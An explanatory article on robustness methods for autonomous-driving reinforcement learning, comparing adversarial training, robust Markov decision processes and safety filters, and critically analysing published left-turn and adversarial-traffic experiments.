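# Adversarial training, robust Markov decision processes and safety filters for autonomous driving: how they compare and how far they transfer to real roads

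## Driving with uncertain traffic and imperfect sensors

An autonomous vehicle measures its surroundings and chooses how to steer, accelerate or brake many times a second. The rule that turns measurements into commands is called the policy, and in many research systems it is a neural network. Engineers often train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which it improves through trial and error against a numerical score. Most of this training happens in simulation, because a policy that crashes thousands of times while learning would be too dangerous on a street. But a simulator only imitates the world, so a policy can perform well in simulation and worse outside it. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) describe this as a reality gap in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*.

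No model predicts exactly what other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will do, and sensors measure positions and speeds with errors. Researchers have developed three families of methods to handle this uncertainty. Adversarial training exposes the driving policy, as it learns, to disturbances that a search procedure has chosen to make it fail. Robust Markov decision processes rate a policy by its worst result over a range of possible traffic behaviour. Safety filters leave the learned policy unchanged and check each command before the vehicle carries it out.

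### A car-following problem

In a simple example, the car under the policy's control (the ego vehicle) travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road, 35 m behind another car (the lead vehicle) doing 15 m/s. The gap shrinks by 5 m every second, so at constant speeds the two would touch after 7 seconds. Adaptive cruise control, a driver-assistance function in many cars on sale today, deals with this situation. It estimates the lead vehicle's distance and relative speed from camera images, sometimes combined with radar, and adjusts the ego vehicle's speed accordingly (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*).

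Reinforcement learning usually treats such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP: a model of step-by-step decisions with states, actions, probabilities of the next state, and rewards. The state is the information about the present needed to predict what comes next. In this example, three numbers are enough: the ego speed, the lead speed and the gap, written (20, 15, 35). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that such compact states are often enough for car following, whereas lane changes and intersections require data on several surrounding vehicles. The action is the ego vehicle's acceleration. Real controllers choose it many times a second, but this example uses one-second steps to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

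Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. If the ego vehicle brakes gently at 1 m/s² and the lead driver holds speed, the state one second later is (19, 15, 30.5). If the lead driver brakes hard at 6 m/s², it is (19, 9, 27.5). A traffic model might give the first outcome a probability of 98% and the second 2%. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the cars got there.

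The reward is a number that the policy earns at each step. For car following, Li and colleagues find rewards built around a desired speed and distance, often with two stand-ins for danger. One is time to collision, the 7 seconds above. The other is time headway, the time the ego vehicle needs to cover the gap at its present speed, here 1.75 seconds. Designers weigh such terms against each other, and the weights decide much of the driving style, because a heavy penalty for short headways produces a slower car. A policy $\pi$ gives each possible action a probability in each state, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

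$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_{t}\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Most learning algorithms for driving don't use explicit transition probabilities. They run the simulator and adjust the policy to what happens there, so the policy fits the simulated drivers. If those drivers brake hard in 2% of cases, the policy suits roads where real drivers do the same.

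### What the lead driver does and what the sensor reports

Traffic uncertainty concerns the next state, because nobody can measure in advance whether the lead driver will brake. Suppose both cars can brake at 6 m/s², and the lead driver brakes to a standstill just after the ego vehicle's policy has chosen to hold 20 m/s for another second. The lead vehicle stops after 18.75 m. The ego vehicle covers 20 m during that second and 33.3 m while braking, or 53.3 m in all. The 35 m gap plus the lead vehicle's 18.75 m gives it 53.75 m, so it stops with about 0.4 m to spare.

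Sensing uncertainty is uncertainty about the present state. Suppose the sensor again reports a gap of 35 m, but the true gap is 32 m. The policy receives the same input as before and issues the same commands, but the ego vehicle now needs 2.6 m more than it has and hits the car in front. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a navigation example of the same problem, in which a car plans a sound route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

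Sensor errors and uncertain traffic change the MDP in different ways. Zhang and colleagues define a state-adversarial MDP, in which the policy acts on a false reading $\nu(s)$ while the environment transitions from the true state $s$. In a robust MDP, the policy receives the true state, and the transition probabilities are uncertain. Schott and colleagues add that a false reading affects the future only if it changes the policy's decision, whereas a change in the dynamics affects the rest of the drive even if it lasts a single step. Under their scheme, an execution fault, such as a steering angle slightly larger than the command, counts as a change in the dynamics because the vehicle ends up in a different place.

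A method for one kind of uncertainty can therefore leave the other unaddressed. A planner that allows for hard braking calculates its safety margin from the measured gap. In the example that margin was 0.4 m, and a sensor error of 3 m is about seven times as large. Zhang and colleagues prove that false readings can reduce a policy's return by only a limited amount if its action probabilities change little across all the readings an adversary may substitute. A policy trained on that principle brakes about equally at readings of 32, 35 and 38 m, but it will still follow too closely if no lead driver in its training ever braked hard.

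Disturbed observations and uncertain dynamics also differ mathematically. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy, and that policy need not randomise. Zhang and colleagues construct a small problem with worst-case false readings in which some randomised policies beat every non-randomised one and no policy is best from every starting state. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) accordingly treats methods against disturbed inputs as "orthogonal" to uncertainty about dynamics. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, mostly in robot control, with disturbances to observations, actions and environment. They attribute part of the fragility of existing robust policies to being designed against only one type of disturbance, though in their experiments even a disturbance at a single stage was often enough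 to expose a weakness.

### Random, systematic and chosen errors

A 3 m error in the measured gap can be random or systematic, and the remedies differ. Random errors scatter around the true value. If independent readings of the gap have a standard deviation of 3 m, the average of nine has a standard deviation of 1 m, so filtering successive readings helps, although it adds some delay while the cars close in. Systematic error has a constant direction, so averaging does not remove it. A badly calibrated sensor that always reads 3 m too long will have an average that is also 3 m too long. Only comparison with an independent measurement reveals this error, and a simulator test that adds zero-mean noise does not show its effects.

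An adversary can also choose the sensor error. The adversary is usually a computer search, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it can represent the worst case of ordinary measurement noise, not only a deliberate attack. They limit it to a set of permitted false readings around each true state. With a perturbation size ε of 3 m, a true gap of 35 m may appear as anything from 32 to 38 m. Such an error is dangerous because of its timing. It can stay at zero for minutes and then make the gap appear 3 m longer in the second when the lead driver brakes. Zhou and colleagues attacked the camera input of a cruise-control system and report that choosing the moment according to the driving situation caused 28.6 times as many hazards as attacking at random.

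Good results under random noise are weak evidence that a policy can handle errors chosen to make it fail. Good results under such errors are better evidence that it can handle random noise, but only for noise within the limit ε, and only if the search found the worst case. A weak search makes the policy look more robust than it is. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so it occasionally exceeds any ε a designer picks.

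The same distinctions apply to traffic. A lead driver may brake at random moments, may habitually brake later and harder than the simulated drivers, or, in a test program, may brake at the worst moment for the car behind. The benchmark of Gu and colleagues likewise has separate settings for random noise, lasting shifts in physical parameters and adversarial disturbance.

### Three families of methods

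Adversarial training changes the data from which the policy learns. In the notation of Schott and colleagues it solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ J(\pi,\delta),$$

where $J$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ under a disturbance $\delta$. The adversary looks in the permitted set $\Delta$ for the disturbance with the highest cost, and training looks for a policy that keeps this highest cost low. In the car-following problem the adversary might shift each gap reading by up to 3 m, or it might drive the lead vehicle. The engineer has to specify beforehand which quantities it may touch, what it tries to achieve and how far it may go; *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses that last limit as the radius of the set. The method also needs a simulator, or some other safe place for the policy to fail. Once training ends the adversary is gone, and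 nothing on the vehicle checks the policy's commands. Nor does the recipe work automatically. Zhang and colleagues found that simply adding attacked states to the training data made learning unstable in most of their environments, or else gave little protection against strong attacks.

A robust MDP changes the objective of planning from the best expected reward to the best worst-case expected reward. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the ordinary model assumes exactly known transition probabilities, though in practice people estimate them from limited data. The robust version replaces each exact value with an uncertainty set, and an imaginary opponent, conventionally called "nature", picks the member of the set that is worst for the policy. Suppose that holding speed for the next second earns 10 points if the lead driver carries on and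 −100 if the lead driver brakes hard, while easing off earns 6 points either way. With a braking probability of 2%, holding speed is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 points, so the ordinary solution is to hold speed. If the data only show that the probability is between 1% and 10%, holding speed is worth −1 in the worst case, so the robust solution is to ease off. If the true probability is 2%, easing off earns 1.8 points less on average at that step. A robust form of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for MDPs, extends this comparison to a whole drive.

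A robust policy depends on the uncertainty set, which someone must specify. If the set is too small, it leaves out the kind of driver who causes a crash. Schott and colleagues warn that if it is far too large, the policy has to be equally good in every conceivable world and drifts towards choosing all actions with equal probability.

A safety filter sits between the policy and the controls. It passes a command through if it can show that the vehicle will stay safe, and otherwise substitutes another. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews filters that rely on a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. One such design, model predictive shielding, simulates the policy's command for one step and then the backup. In the car-following problem, where the lead driver might brake at 6 m/s² at any time, this is the calculation that left 0.4 m, so the filter lets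 the ego vehicle hold 20 m/s for one second. If the lead vehicle has kept its speed of 15 m/s during that second, the gap is now 30 m. The same check then fails by 4.6 m, and the filter replaces the policy's command with the backup.

Depending on its design, the filter then either replaces the action or projects it onto the nearest permitted one, a distinction made in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026). Replacement would mean full braking at 6 m/s², while projection would mean slowing at about 1.23 m/s², the gentlest deceleration that passes the check. Many projecting filters define the permitted actions using a control barrier function, a function of the state that must stay non-negative.

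Either way, the ego vehicle slows down although the lead driver has not braked and may never brake. Kim and colleagues identify a related source of conservatism (speed or progress given up for protection against events that may not occur). The filter checks whether the backup manoeuvre would still work, and it can intervene even where the policy would have stayed safe on its own. The designer must provide a model of the vehicle, a definition of the safe states, a working backup and, in traffic, an assumed limit on what other road users may do. The filter's calculation also assumes that the sensor data are current and the state estimate is accurate, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends separate monitors for out-of-date data and for uncertainty in the estimate.

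The three families of methods act at different points, so engineers can combine them. For example, they can train a policy with a robust objective against an adversary that drives the lead vehicle, then deploy it with a safety filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which studies competitive robot games, not cars, uses the same robust filter during training and deployment, so the policy learns tactics that trigger fewer overrides. Schott and colleagues caution that stacking defences does not by itself improve robustness. In the running example, a filter that receives a gap of 35 m when the true gap is 32 m permits the second of driving at 20 m/s that leads to the collision, however the policy was trained.

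### Reading a test result

A published figure for any of these methods means little unless the reader knows what disturbance the test allowed, where the disturbance came from, how much the protection reduced speed, progress or completed manoeuvres when nothing was wrong, and what vehicle the researchers used. "Robust to sensor error" could refer to 10 cm or to 3 m, and many papers give ε in the scaled units of a network's input, which a reader must convert before comparing it with a real sensor. The disturbance may come from a random-number generator, the same adversary that the policy trained against, or a new and stronger one. Simulated cars, scale models on a laboratory floor, full-size cars on a closed track and cars in public traffic differ in nearly everything that the methods assume, from braking response to the habits of other drivers.

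Success rate, collision rate and the vehicle's average speed recur as measures in the experiments. Success rate is the share of test episodes that end at the goal without a collision, and collision rate is the share with a collision. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because an episode can also run out of time.

Success rate, collision rate and average speed are each easy to improve at the expense of the others. For example, a car that stays parked never collides but never completes a drive. Suppose that one policy completes 92 of 100 drives and collides in the other 8, at an average of 18 m/s, while another completes 80, collides once and gets stuck 19 times, at 13 m/s. The first has a higher success rate and speed, but the second has fewer collisions, so a paper that reports only one metric can make either look better. If speed is measured only until the moment of impact, a policy that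 crashes early at high speed can also raise its average. Collision rate ignores severity, counting a touch at walking pace the same as an impact at 15 m/s.

Small samples are also a problem, because the lower a policy's collision rate is, the more test drives it takes to demonstrate it. After 100 independent test drives without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

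## Training against false sensor readings: the left-turn experiments

In an unprotected left turn, the driver has no green arrow and must cross the path of oncoming traffic. The driver has to judge the distance and speed of each approaching car, and an error of a few metres can cause a collision. A research group at Beijing Jiaotong University used this manoeuvre to test two driving policies trained against false sensor readings. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called IGCARL (intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning). *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) follows with CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning). Both studies ran in the traffic simulator SUMO and compared their method with an older one, DARRL, from *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware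 robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024).

### Acting on a false state

The underlying problem is the state-adversarial MDP of Zhang and colleagues, in which an adversary $\nu$ picks the policy's reading from a permitted set $B(s)$ around the true state $s$. In symbols, each step runs as follows:

$$\hat{s}_t \sim \nu(\cdot \mid s_t),\ \ \hat{s}_t \in B(s_t); \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t); \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

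The policy $\pi$ chooses its action from the false reading $\hat{s}_t$, while the transition probabilities $p$ apply to the true state $s_t$.

For a fixed driving policy, finding the worst adversary means solving an ordinary MDP. The adversary's action is the choice of reading, its reward is the negative of the driving reward, and the driving policy is part of its environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, therefore trained adversaries by reinforcement learning. A strong earlier attack had made simulated legged robots stop, while the learned adversary made them run away from the goal. It also reduced the rewards of policies that had received robust training, so a policy that withstands one attack may still fail against a stronger one.

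The same study separates two reasons why a policy fails: the neural network may react wildly to tiny changes in its input, which smoother networks help with, or the policy itself may be poor. The researchers built a small grid world with a target and several traps, and stored the policy in a table, so no neural network was involved. An adversary that could shift the reported position by one cell still drove the agent into a trap repeatedly. A policy that used its past observations coped with the same adversary. The equivalent in driving would be to notice that an oncoming car measured at 50, 45 and 40 m cannot suddenly be back at 50 m.

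False readings also weaken what theory can promise. Besides showing that a single best policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues bound the loss that the worst adversary can cause:

$$\max_{s}\left[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\right] \le 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\ \max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big).$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the expected return with true readings, $\tilde V_\pi$ is the return under the worst adversary, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute size. The total variation distance, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, measures from 0 to 1 how far a false reading shifts the policy's action probabilities. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in both left-turn studies, the factor in front of $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$. But no policy can lose more than 200 times $R_{\max}$, because discounted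 returns lie between −100 and 100 times that value. The bound is therefore informative only if $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is below about 0.01 in every state. It gives a reason to keep the policy's reactions steady, but no useful guarantee for a policy that exceeds this threshold.

### The simulated intersection

In both left-turn studies, the policy receives the ego vehicle's speed and heading, along with the distance, direction and motion of the nearest vehicle in each of six positions around it: front, rear, front left, front right, rear left and rear right. Wei and colleagues count 26 input numbers and set the detection range at 200 m. The policy outputs only an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s², so it does not steer. Vehicles travel at up to 15 m/s, a new one appears with a probability of 0.5 each second, and an episode lasts at most 30 steps.

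The driving reward at each step is

$$r_t = \frac{v_t}{v_{\max}} - c_t,$$

where $v_t$ is the ego vehicle's speed, $v_{\max}$ is 15 m/s, and $c_t$ is 1 if the vehicle collides and 0 otherwise. The adversary may change every number in the policy's input by up to ε at the same time.

### From a target action to a false reading

Suppose that an oncoming car is close and that the policy, given the true readings, would brake at 5 m/s². In IGCARL the adversary is a second neural network, which receives the true readings and picks the acceleration it wants the ego vehicle to carry out, say +3 m/s². A gradient search then looks for a false reading that produces this action. It calculates how each input affects the policy's output and moves each input by ε/50 in the direction that brings the output closer to the target. After 50 such moves, none of which may take an input beyond ε, the search has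 an approximate solution to

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \left\lVert a^{\mathrm{adv}}-\pi(o+\delta)\right\rVert^2,$$

where $o$ is the true observation, $\delta$ the change and $a^{\mathrm{adv}}$ the target. The ego vehicle carries out whatever the policy outputs for the altered reading. That may fall short of the target if ε is small. The adversary earns a reward of 1 for a collision and nothing otherwise, and both networks learn from the outcome.

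The driving policy meanwhile learns under two constraints. The consistency constraint keeps the average squared difference between its actions on true and false readings below 0.01. In an example from Fan and colleagues, braking at 5 m/s² on the true reading and 6 m/s² on the false one is tolerable, but switching from braking to accelerating is not. The collision-risk constraint applies to the policy's actions on true readings, because a policy trained on falsified readings might otherwise respond wrongly to true ones. The adversary's network has learned to estimate how likely an action is to lead to a crash, and the policy must choose actions for which this network estimates a low crash risk. Each constraint has a penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that grows during training while the policy violates the constraint and shrinks when it complies.

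Consistency alone would be a poor goal, since a car that always accelerates at the same rate is perfectly consistent. Local steadiness doesn't guarantee safety either. Fan and colleagues measured how much small changes to five sample observations altered each policy's action. TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced the steadiest of the comparison policies, but it completed only about 5% of turns under the strongest attack. The theoretical bound depends on the state in which a policy is weakest, and five observations give little information about that state.

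DARRL, by He and colleagues, similarly pairs an attacker that tries to cause collisions with a driving policy that maximises its return while keeping the attack's effect on its actions and its safety cost within bounds. They tested it on a highway, at an on-ramp and at an intersection. Fan and colleagues object that DARRL's attacker optimises each step separately. IGCARL's adversary learns over whole episodes, so it can make the car approach the intersection slightly too fast and exploit that speed several steps later. Fan and colleagues replayed one episode for five of the methods at ε = 0.05. Every policy except IGCARL's crashed around steps 15 to 20, while crossing the intersection and after several steps of attack.

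### What the adversary gets paid for

Many earlier methods train the driving policy in a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains exactly what the policy loses. This can go wrong with the driving reward above, because the adversary can score better by immobilising the car than by making it crash. Ignoring discounting, a car that stands still for all 30 steps earns 0 points, while one that drives at full speed and crashes on the fifteenth step earns 14.

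In a general-sum game, the two sides have separately defined rewards. IGCARL and CARRL both reward the adversary only for collisions, so training concentrates on the false readings that lead to them. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Less is More* that attacks on the total reward often cause little more than abrupt braking or acceleration. But an adversary rewarded only for collisions gains nothing by finding false readings that leave the car stranded in the middle of an intersection, so the tests are weak evidence about that kind of failure.

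### Five false readings instead of thirty

IGCARL's adversary falsifies the readings at every step. CARRL's adversary can do so at no more than five steps in an episode, and it has to learn which steps matter. Wei and colleagues argue that this limit is closer to real driving, where danger is concentrated in a few moments. They add that constant attack leaves the driving policy with too little experience of correct readings.

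A few well-timed false readings can make an unprotected policy crash. In most of the cases tested, the attack in *Less is More* caused collisions in more than 90% of left turns with at most three false readings. Such attacks work better on some manoeuvres than others. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) trained an attacker to imitate successful earlier attacks. With at most four false readings and ε = 0.05, it caused collisions in 51% of left turns but only 16% of merges from an on-ramp. With seven false readings and ε = 0.1, the rates were 83% and 46%.

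At each step, CARRL's adversary chooses whether to attack and which acceleration to aim for. It receives the true readings, the action the policy would take without an attack, and the number of attacks it has left. On steps without an attack, the target acceleration has no effect on the car, so the training algorithm adjusts only the choice of whether to attack.

The limit of five creates a shortage of training data. In an episode of 30 steps, at most 17% of the policy's experience comes from false readings. CARRL therefore stores attacked and normal steps separately and draws half of every training batch from each store. It also applies the consistency constraint only to the attacked steps:

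$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s_t)\big)\ \middle|\ \text{attack at step } t\right]\le 0.1.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it compares the policy's action probabilities given the true reading $s_t$ with those given the false reading $\tilde s_t$. On unattacked steps the two readings are identical and the divergence is zero, so including those steps would lower the average and understate how strongly the policy reacted to attacks.

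### Success rates in the two studies

Both studies compare their method with the same six others. PPO, SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement learning algorithms with no special protection. SAC-Lagrangian adds a constraint on safety violations to SAC, and FNI adds a learned estimate of danger, but neither trains on false readings. DARRL does. The IGCARL study used 200 test episodes, with these success rates in per cent:

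| Method | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.00 | 41.30 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| SAC | 100.00 | 99.20 | 35.38 | 6.50 |
| TD3 | 74.40 | 57.00 | 3.38 | 5.33 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 100.00 | 98.50 | 16.75 | 4.83 |
| FNI | 100.00 | 90.40 | 50.25 | 7.00 |
| DARRL | 98.50 | 97.40 | 57.25 | 68.17 |
| IGCARL | 100.00 | 96.00 | 74.50 | 87.17 |

Fan and colleagues summarise this as an improvement of at least 27.9% over existing methods. That figure is relative (87.17 / 68.17 = 1.279). In absolute terms, IGCARL completes 19 more turns in every 100 than DARRL at ε = 0.05, but it still collides in 12.83% of turns. At other traffic densities, its lead over DARRL at this ε shrank to about 10%.

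At ε = 0.01, ordinary SAC, SAC-Lagrangian and DARRL all did slightly better than IGCARL. This fits *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, a paper on robust reinforcement learning in general, which criticizes preparing for the worst case because it often reduces performance when attacks are weak or absent.

The other oddity is that IGCARL and DARRL both succeed more often at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03. This is impossible for a fixed policy and a perfect adversary, because any change of up to 0.03 is also allowed when the limit is 0.05. Either the adversary missed effective attacks at the larger setting, in which case 87.17% overstates how well IGCARL would do in the true worst case, or the table compares policies trained separately for each ε, in which case it does not show how a single policy degrades as errors grow.

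Wei and colleagues tested CARRL in 500 episodes per training run, with up to five false readings in each. Their success rates, also in per cent, were:

| Method | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.00 | 17.83 | 12.67 | 10.00 |
| SAC | 89.17 | 43.00 | 12.83 | 9.17 |
| TD3 | 87.33 | 42.33 | 17.50 | 10.50 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 96.33 | 68.00 | 48.17 | 38.67 |
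| FNI | 100.00 | 43.67 | 23.33 | 12.67 |
| DARRL | 81.67 | 48.17 | 42.17 | 34.83 |
| CARRL | 100.00 | 96.33 | 95.60 | 61.33 |

CARRL's lead is large at every ε, but its success rate falls by 34 percentage points between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.07. The study's headline figure, a reduction in collisions of at least 22.66%, is in percentage points, unlike the 27.9% for IGCARL. It comes from ε = 0.07, where CARRL collides in 38.67% of episodes and SAC-Lagrangian in 61.33%, a relative reduction of 37%.

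Even with no collisions in 500 attack-free episodes, the true collision rate could be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or one collision in every 170 left turns.

### Why the baselines change places

At ε = 0.05, DARRL beats SAC-Lagrangian by 63 points in the IGCARL study but trails it by 6 in the CARRL study. The 6-point gap means little because DARRL's result varied by ±24 points between training runs. The loss of the 63-point lead is a real difference, and several changes between the studies could have caused it.

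The most obvious difference is the number of false readings. All five methods without adversarial training do better when the adversary can attack only five times, and SAC-Lagrangian improves most, from 4.83% to 48.17%. A policy trained without an adversary drives normally between attacks and may recover from an isolated error. DARRL is the only baseline that does worse, falling from 68.17% to 42.17%. It trained under constant attack, but most of its readings in the CARRL test are correct. Wei and colleagues attribute its worse result to a shortage of correct readings in training.

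But even without an attack, DARRL completed 98.50% of turns in the IGCARL study and only 81.67% in the CARRL study. Arithmetically, that gap accounts for about 17 of the 26 points that it lost at ε = 0.05. SAC's success rate without an attack also fell, from 100% to 89.17%, although SAC involves no adversary. These shifts suggest that training produced different baseline policies or that the traffic had changed. Wei and colleagues control the surrounding cars with SUMO's intelligent driver model, a formula for how simulated drivers keep their distance. Fan and colleagues name only the simulator's lane-changing model. The two adversaries also use different learning algorithms.

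Separating these causes would require running the same finished policies against both kinds of attack, which Wei and colleagues did in part. They removed the limit of five and exposed CARRL, DARRL and a version of CARRL trained under constant attack to false readings at every step. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower than that of the version trained that way, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. If these are percentage points, like the study's headline figure, the share of CARRL's episodes that ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn must have been about 33 points higher. Under constant attack, CARRL seems to have avoided many collisions by failing to finish the turn.

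### The price in speed

CARRL is slower than the other policies even when all its readings are correct. It averages 10.98 m/s, 15% slower than PPO's 12.97 m/s. Wei and colleagues consider the loss of speed justified by the gain in safety. The delay on a single turn is a second or two, but a car that hesitates at every intersection also holds up the traffic behind it.

The lower speed makes the success rates harder to interpret, because some of CARRL's robustness may come from driving slowly rather than from handling false readings well. At the maximum deceleration of 7.6 m/s², a car needs 11.1 m to stop from 12.97 m/s but only 7.9 m from 10.98 m/s. The slower car therefore has about 3 m more to correct a mistake, whatever its cause. Limiting PPO or SAC to 11 m/s and attacking them in the same way would show how much of the robustness comes from speed, but the study does not include this comparison.

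IGCARL loses less speed, averaging 12.57 m/s without attack, about 4% below PPO's 13.05 m/s in the same study. Robust training therefore does not always lead to a 15% slowdown. Each study measures protection against a different attack, so a direct comparison of the two methods would have to test both against the same one.

In the CARRL study, PPO's average speed rises from 12.97 m/s without attack to 13.44 m/s at ε = 0.05, where it collides in 87% of episodes. The adversary often succeeds by making the car go when it should wait, so a higher average speed here is a sign of failure.

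### How large is an ε of 0.05?

Neither study reports how the policy's inputs are scaled, so readers cannot convert ε into physical units with confidence. An ε of 0.05 is an error of 10 m if the network receives distances as fractions of the 200 m detection range, but only 5 cm if it receives them in metres. For speeds, the same ε is an error of 0.75 m/s if the network receives them as fractions of 15 m/s, and 0.05 m/s if it receives them unscaled. The results would be impressive if the errors were 10 m. They would be worrying if the errors were 5 cm, because a policy that collides in one turn out of eight with such small errors could not drive on real sensor data.

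The form of the error is unrealistic in either case. The adversary can alter each input independently, so a car's reported distance may jump between steps while its reported speed stays the same. Real vehicles usually track other road users over time, so they could detect some of these jumps. In other respects the test is too easy. A camera may miss a motorcycle or detect a vehicle that isn't there, and an adversary limited to small numerical changes can't reproduce such failures. The simulated policy starts from a complete list of nearby vehicles, whereas a real car has to get that list from an error-prone perception system. The policy also controls only acceleration, so it can't swerve to avoid a collision or drift out of its lane.

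Both policies also use only the current reading, although the grid-world experiment shows how much memory of earlier readings can help. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) tests a defense that leaves the trained policy unchanged. Several modules each produce a corrected version of the observation, and the policy acts on the average of these versions. In preliminary tests in a simple highway simulator, the combination recovered more reward and avoided more collisions than any single module.

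### Who tested the policies

In each study the main test uses the adversary that its researchers designed for training. Fan and colleagues also tried random noise and a simpler gradient attack on IGCARL, but measured only how far the policy's actions changed, not how often the car crashed. The constant attack on CARRL used CARRL's own adversary without the limit of five. The experience with legged robots is a reason for an outside group to train a new adversary, by a different method, against the finished driving policies.

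Neither study compares adversarial training with a safety filter that checks actions while the car is driving, so the results cannot show which protects a car better. Both studies include SAC-Lagrangian and FNI as competitors and list them under safe reinforcement learning, but these methods try to make the policy safer during training.

No independent group appears to have repeated either experiment. The two studies share four authors, and the CARRL study cites IGCARL but does not compare against it. CARRL's 95.60% and IGCARL's 87.17% were measured under different attacks, so it is unknown which policy is more robust.

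## Training against hostile traffic: adversarial scenarios and self-play

In the left-turn studies, the adversary falsified the policy's readings while the surrounding cars drove normally. An adversary can instead leave the readings correct and control another road user, such as a car that cuts in just ahead of the ego vehicle. The policy then has to learn to manoeuvre safely around hostile traffic.

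*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a method of this kind. "Long tail" refers to the many kinds of dangerous event that each rarely appear in recorded driving. Researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Tongji University and McGill University developed ADV-0 in response to a line of work that began with robots.

### From pushed robots to recorded traffic

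In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning. They trained simulated robots to walk or balance while a second policy learned to push them over. They updated the two policies in turn. Xiaobai Ma, Katherine Driggs-Campbell and Mykel Kochenderfer applied the idea to driving in 2018, in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They also tried a semi-competitive game, in which the two sides' interests only partly conflict. The adversary in this game produced more meaningful disturbances, and the driving policy performed better.

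Closed-loop adversarial training (CAT), which Linrui Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, starts from recorded traffic scenes and changes the path of one other vehicle. A prediction network generates several paths the vehicle might take, and CAT picks the one it estimates is most likely to cause a collision. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, describe this estimate as the product of three factors: how likely the path is in normal traffic, how the ego vehicle would probably move in response, and whether the two paths would then collide.

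ADV-0 raises two objections to such methods. The proposal network stays fixed while the driving policy improves, so it produces fewer and fewer scenes that are still difficult for the policy. The attacker also targets only collisions, whereas the driving policy is trained on a broader reward and can fail in other ways, such as leaving the road.

### The game between the policy and the traffic

ADV-0 sets up the problem as

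$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\psi\in\Psi}\ J(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{P}_\psi).$$

Here $J$ is the ego vehicle's expected return, so higher is better. The driving policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, and the adversary has parameters $\psi$. The adversary changes the transition probabilities $\mathcal{P}_\psi$ by changing how other vehicles move, and the set $\Psi$ restricts those vehicles to physically plausible behaviour. A formal robust MDP has the same worst-case structure, and ADV-0 approximates the worst case by searching for traffic that lowers $J$.

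The reward increases with progress along the route and falls when the car collides or leaves the road. The game is zero-sum, so the adversary can gain by immobilising the car. IGCARL and CARRL avoided zero-sum games for this reason, but ADV-0 uses one so that the policy practises against traffic that leaves it stranded at an intersection as well as traffic that hits it.

Training alternates between two loops. The outer loop improves the driving policy against a fixed adversary, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The inner loop improves the adversary against a fixed driving policy, first by re-weighting plausible trajectories and then by updating the network that generates them.

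### Re-weighting plausible trajectories

Let $X$ stand for the map and the initial traffic, and $Y$ for a possible future trajectory of the other vehicle. A generator trained on recorded driving supplies the prior, which is the probability of each trajectory in normal traffic. In theory the best adversary chooses trajectories with probability

$$P^*(Y\mid X)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\mathrm{prior}}(Y\mid X)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{J(\pi_\theta,Y)}{\tau}\right),$$

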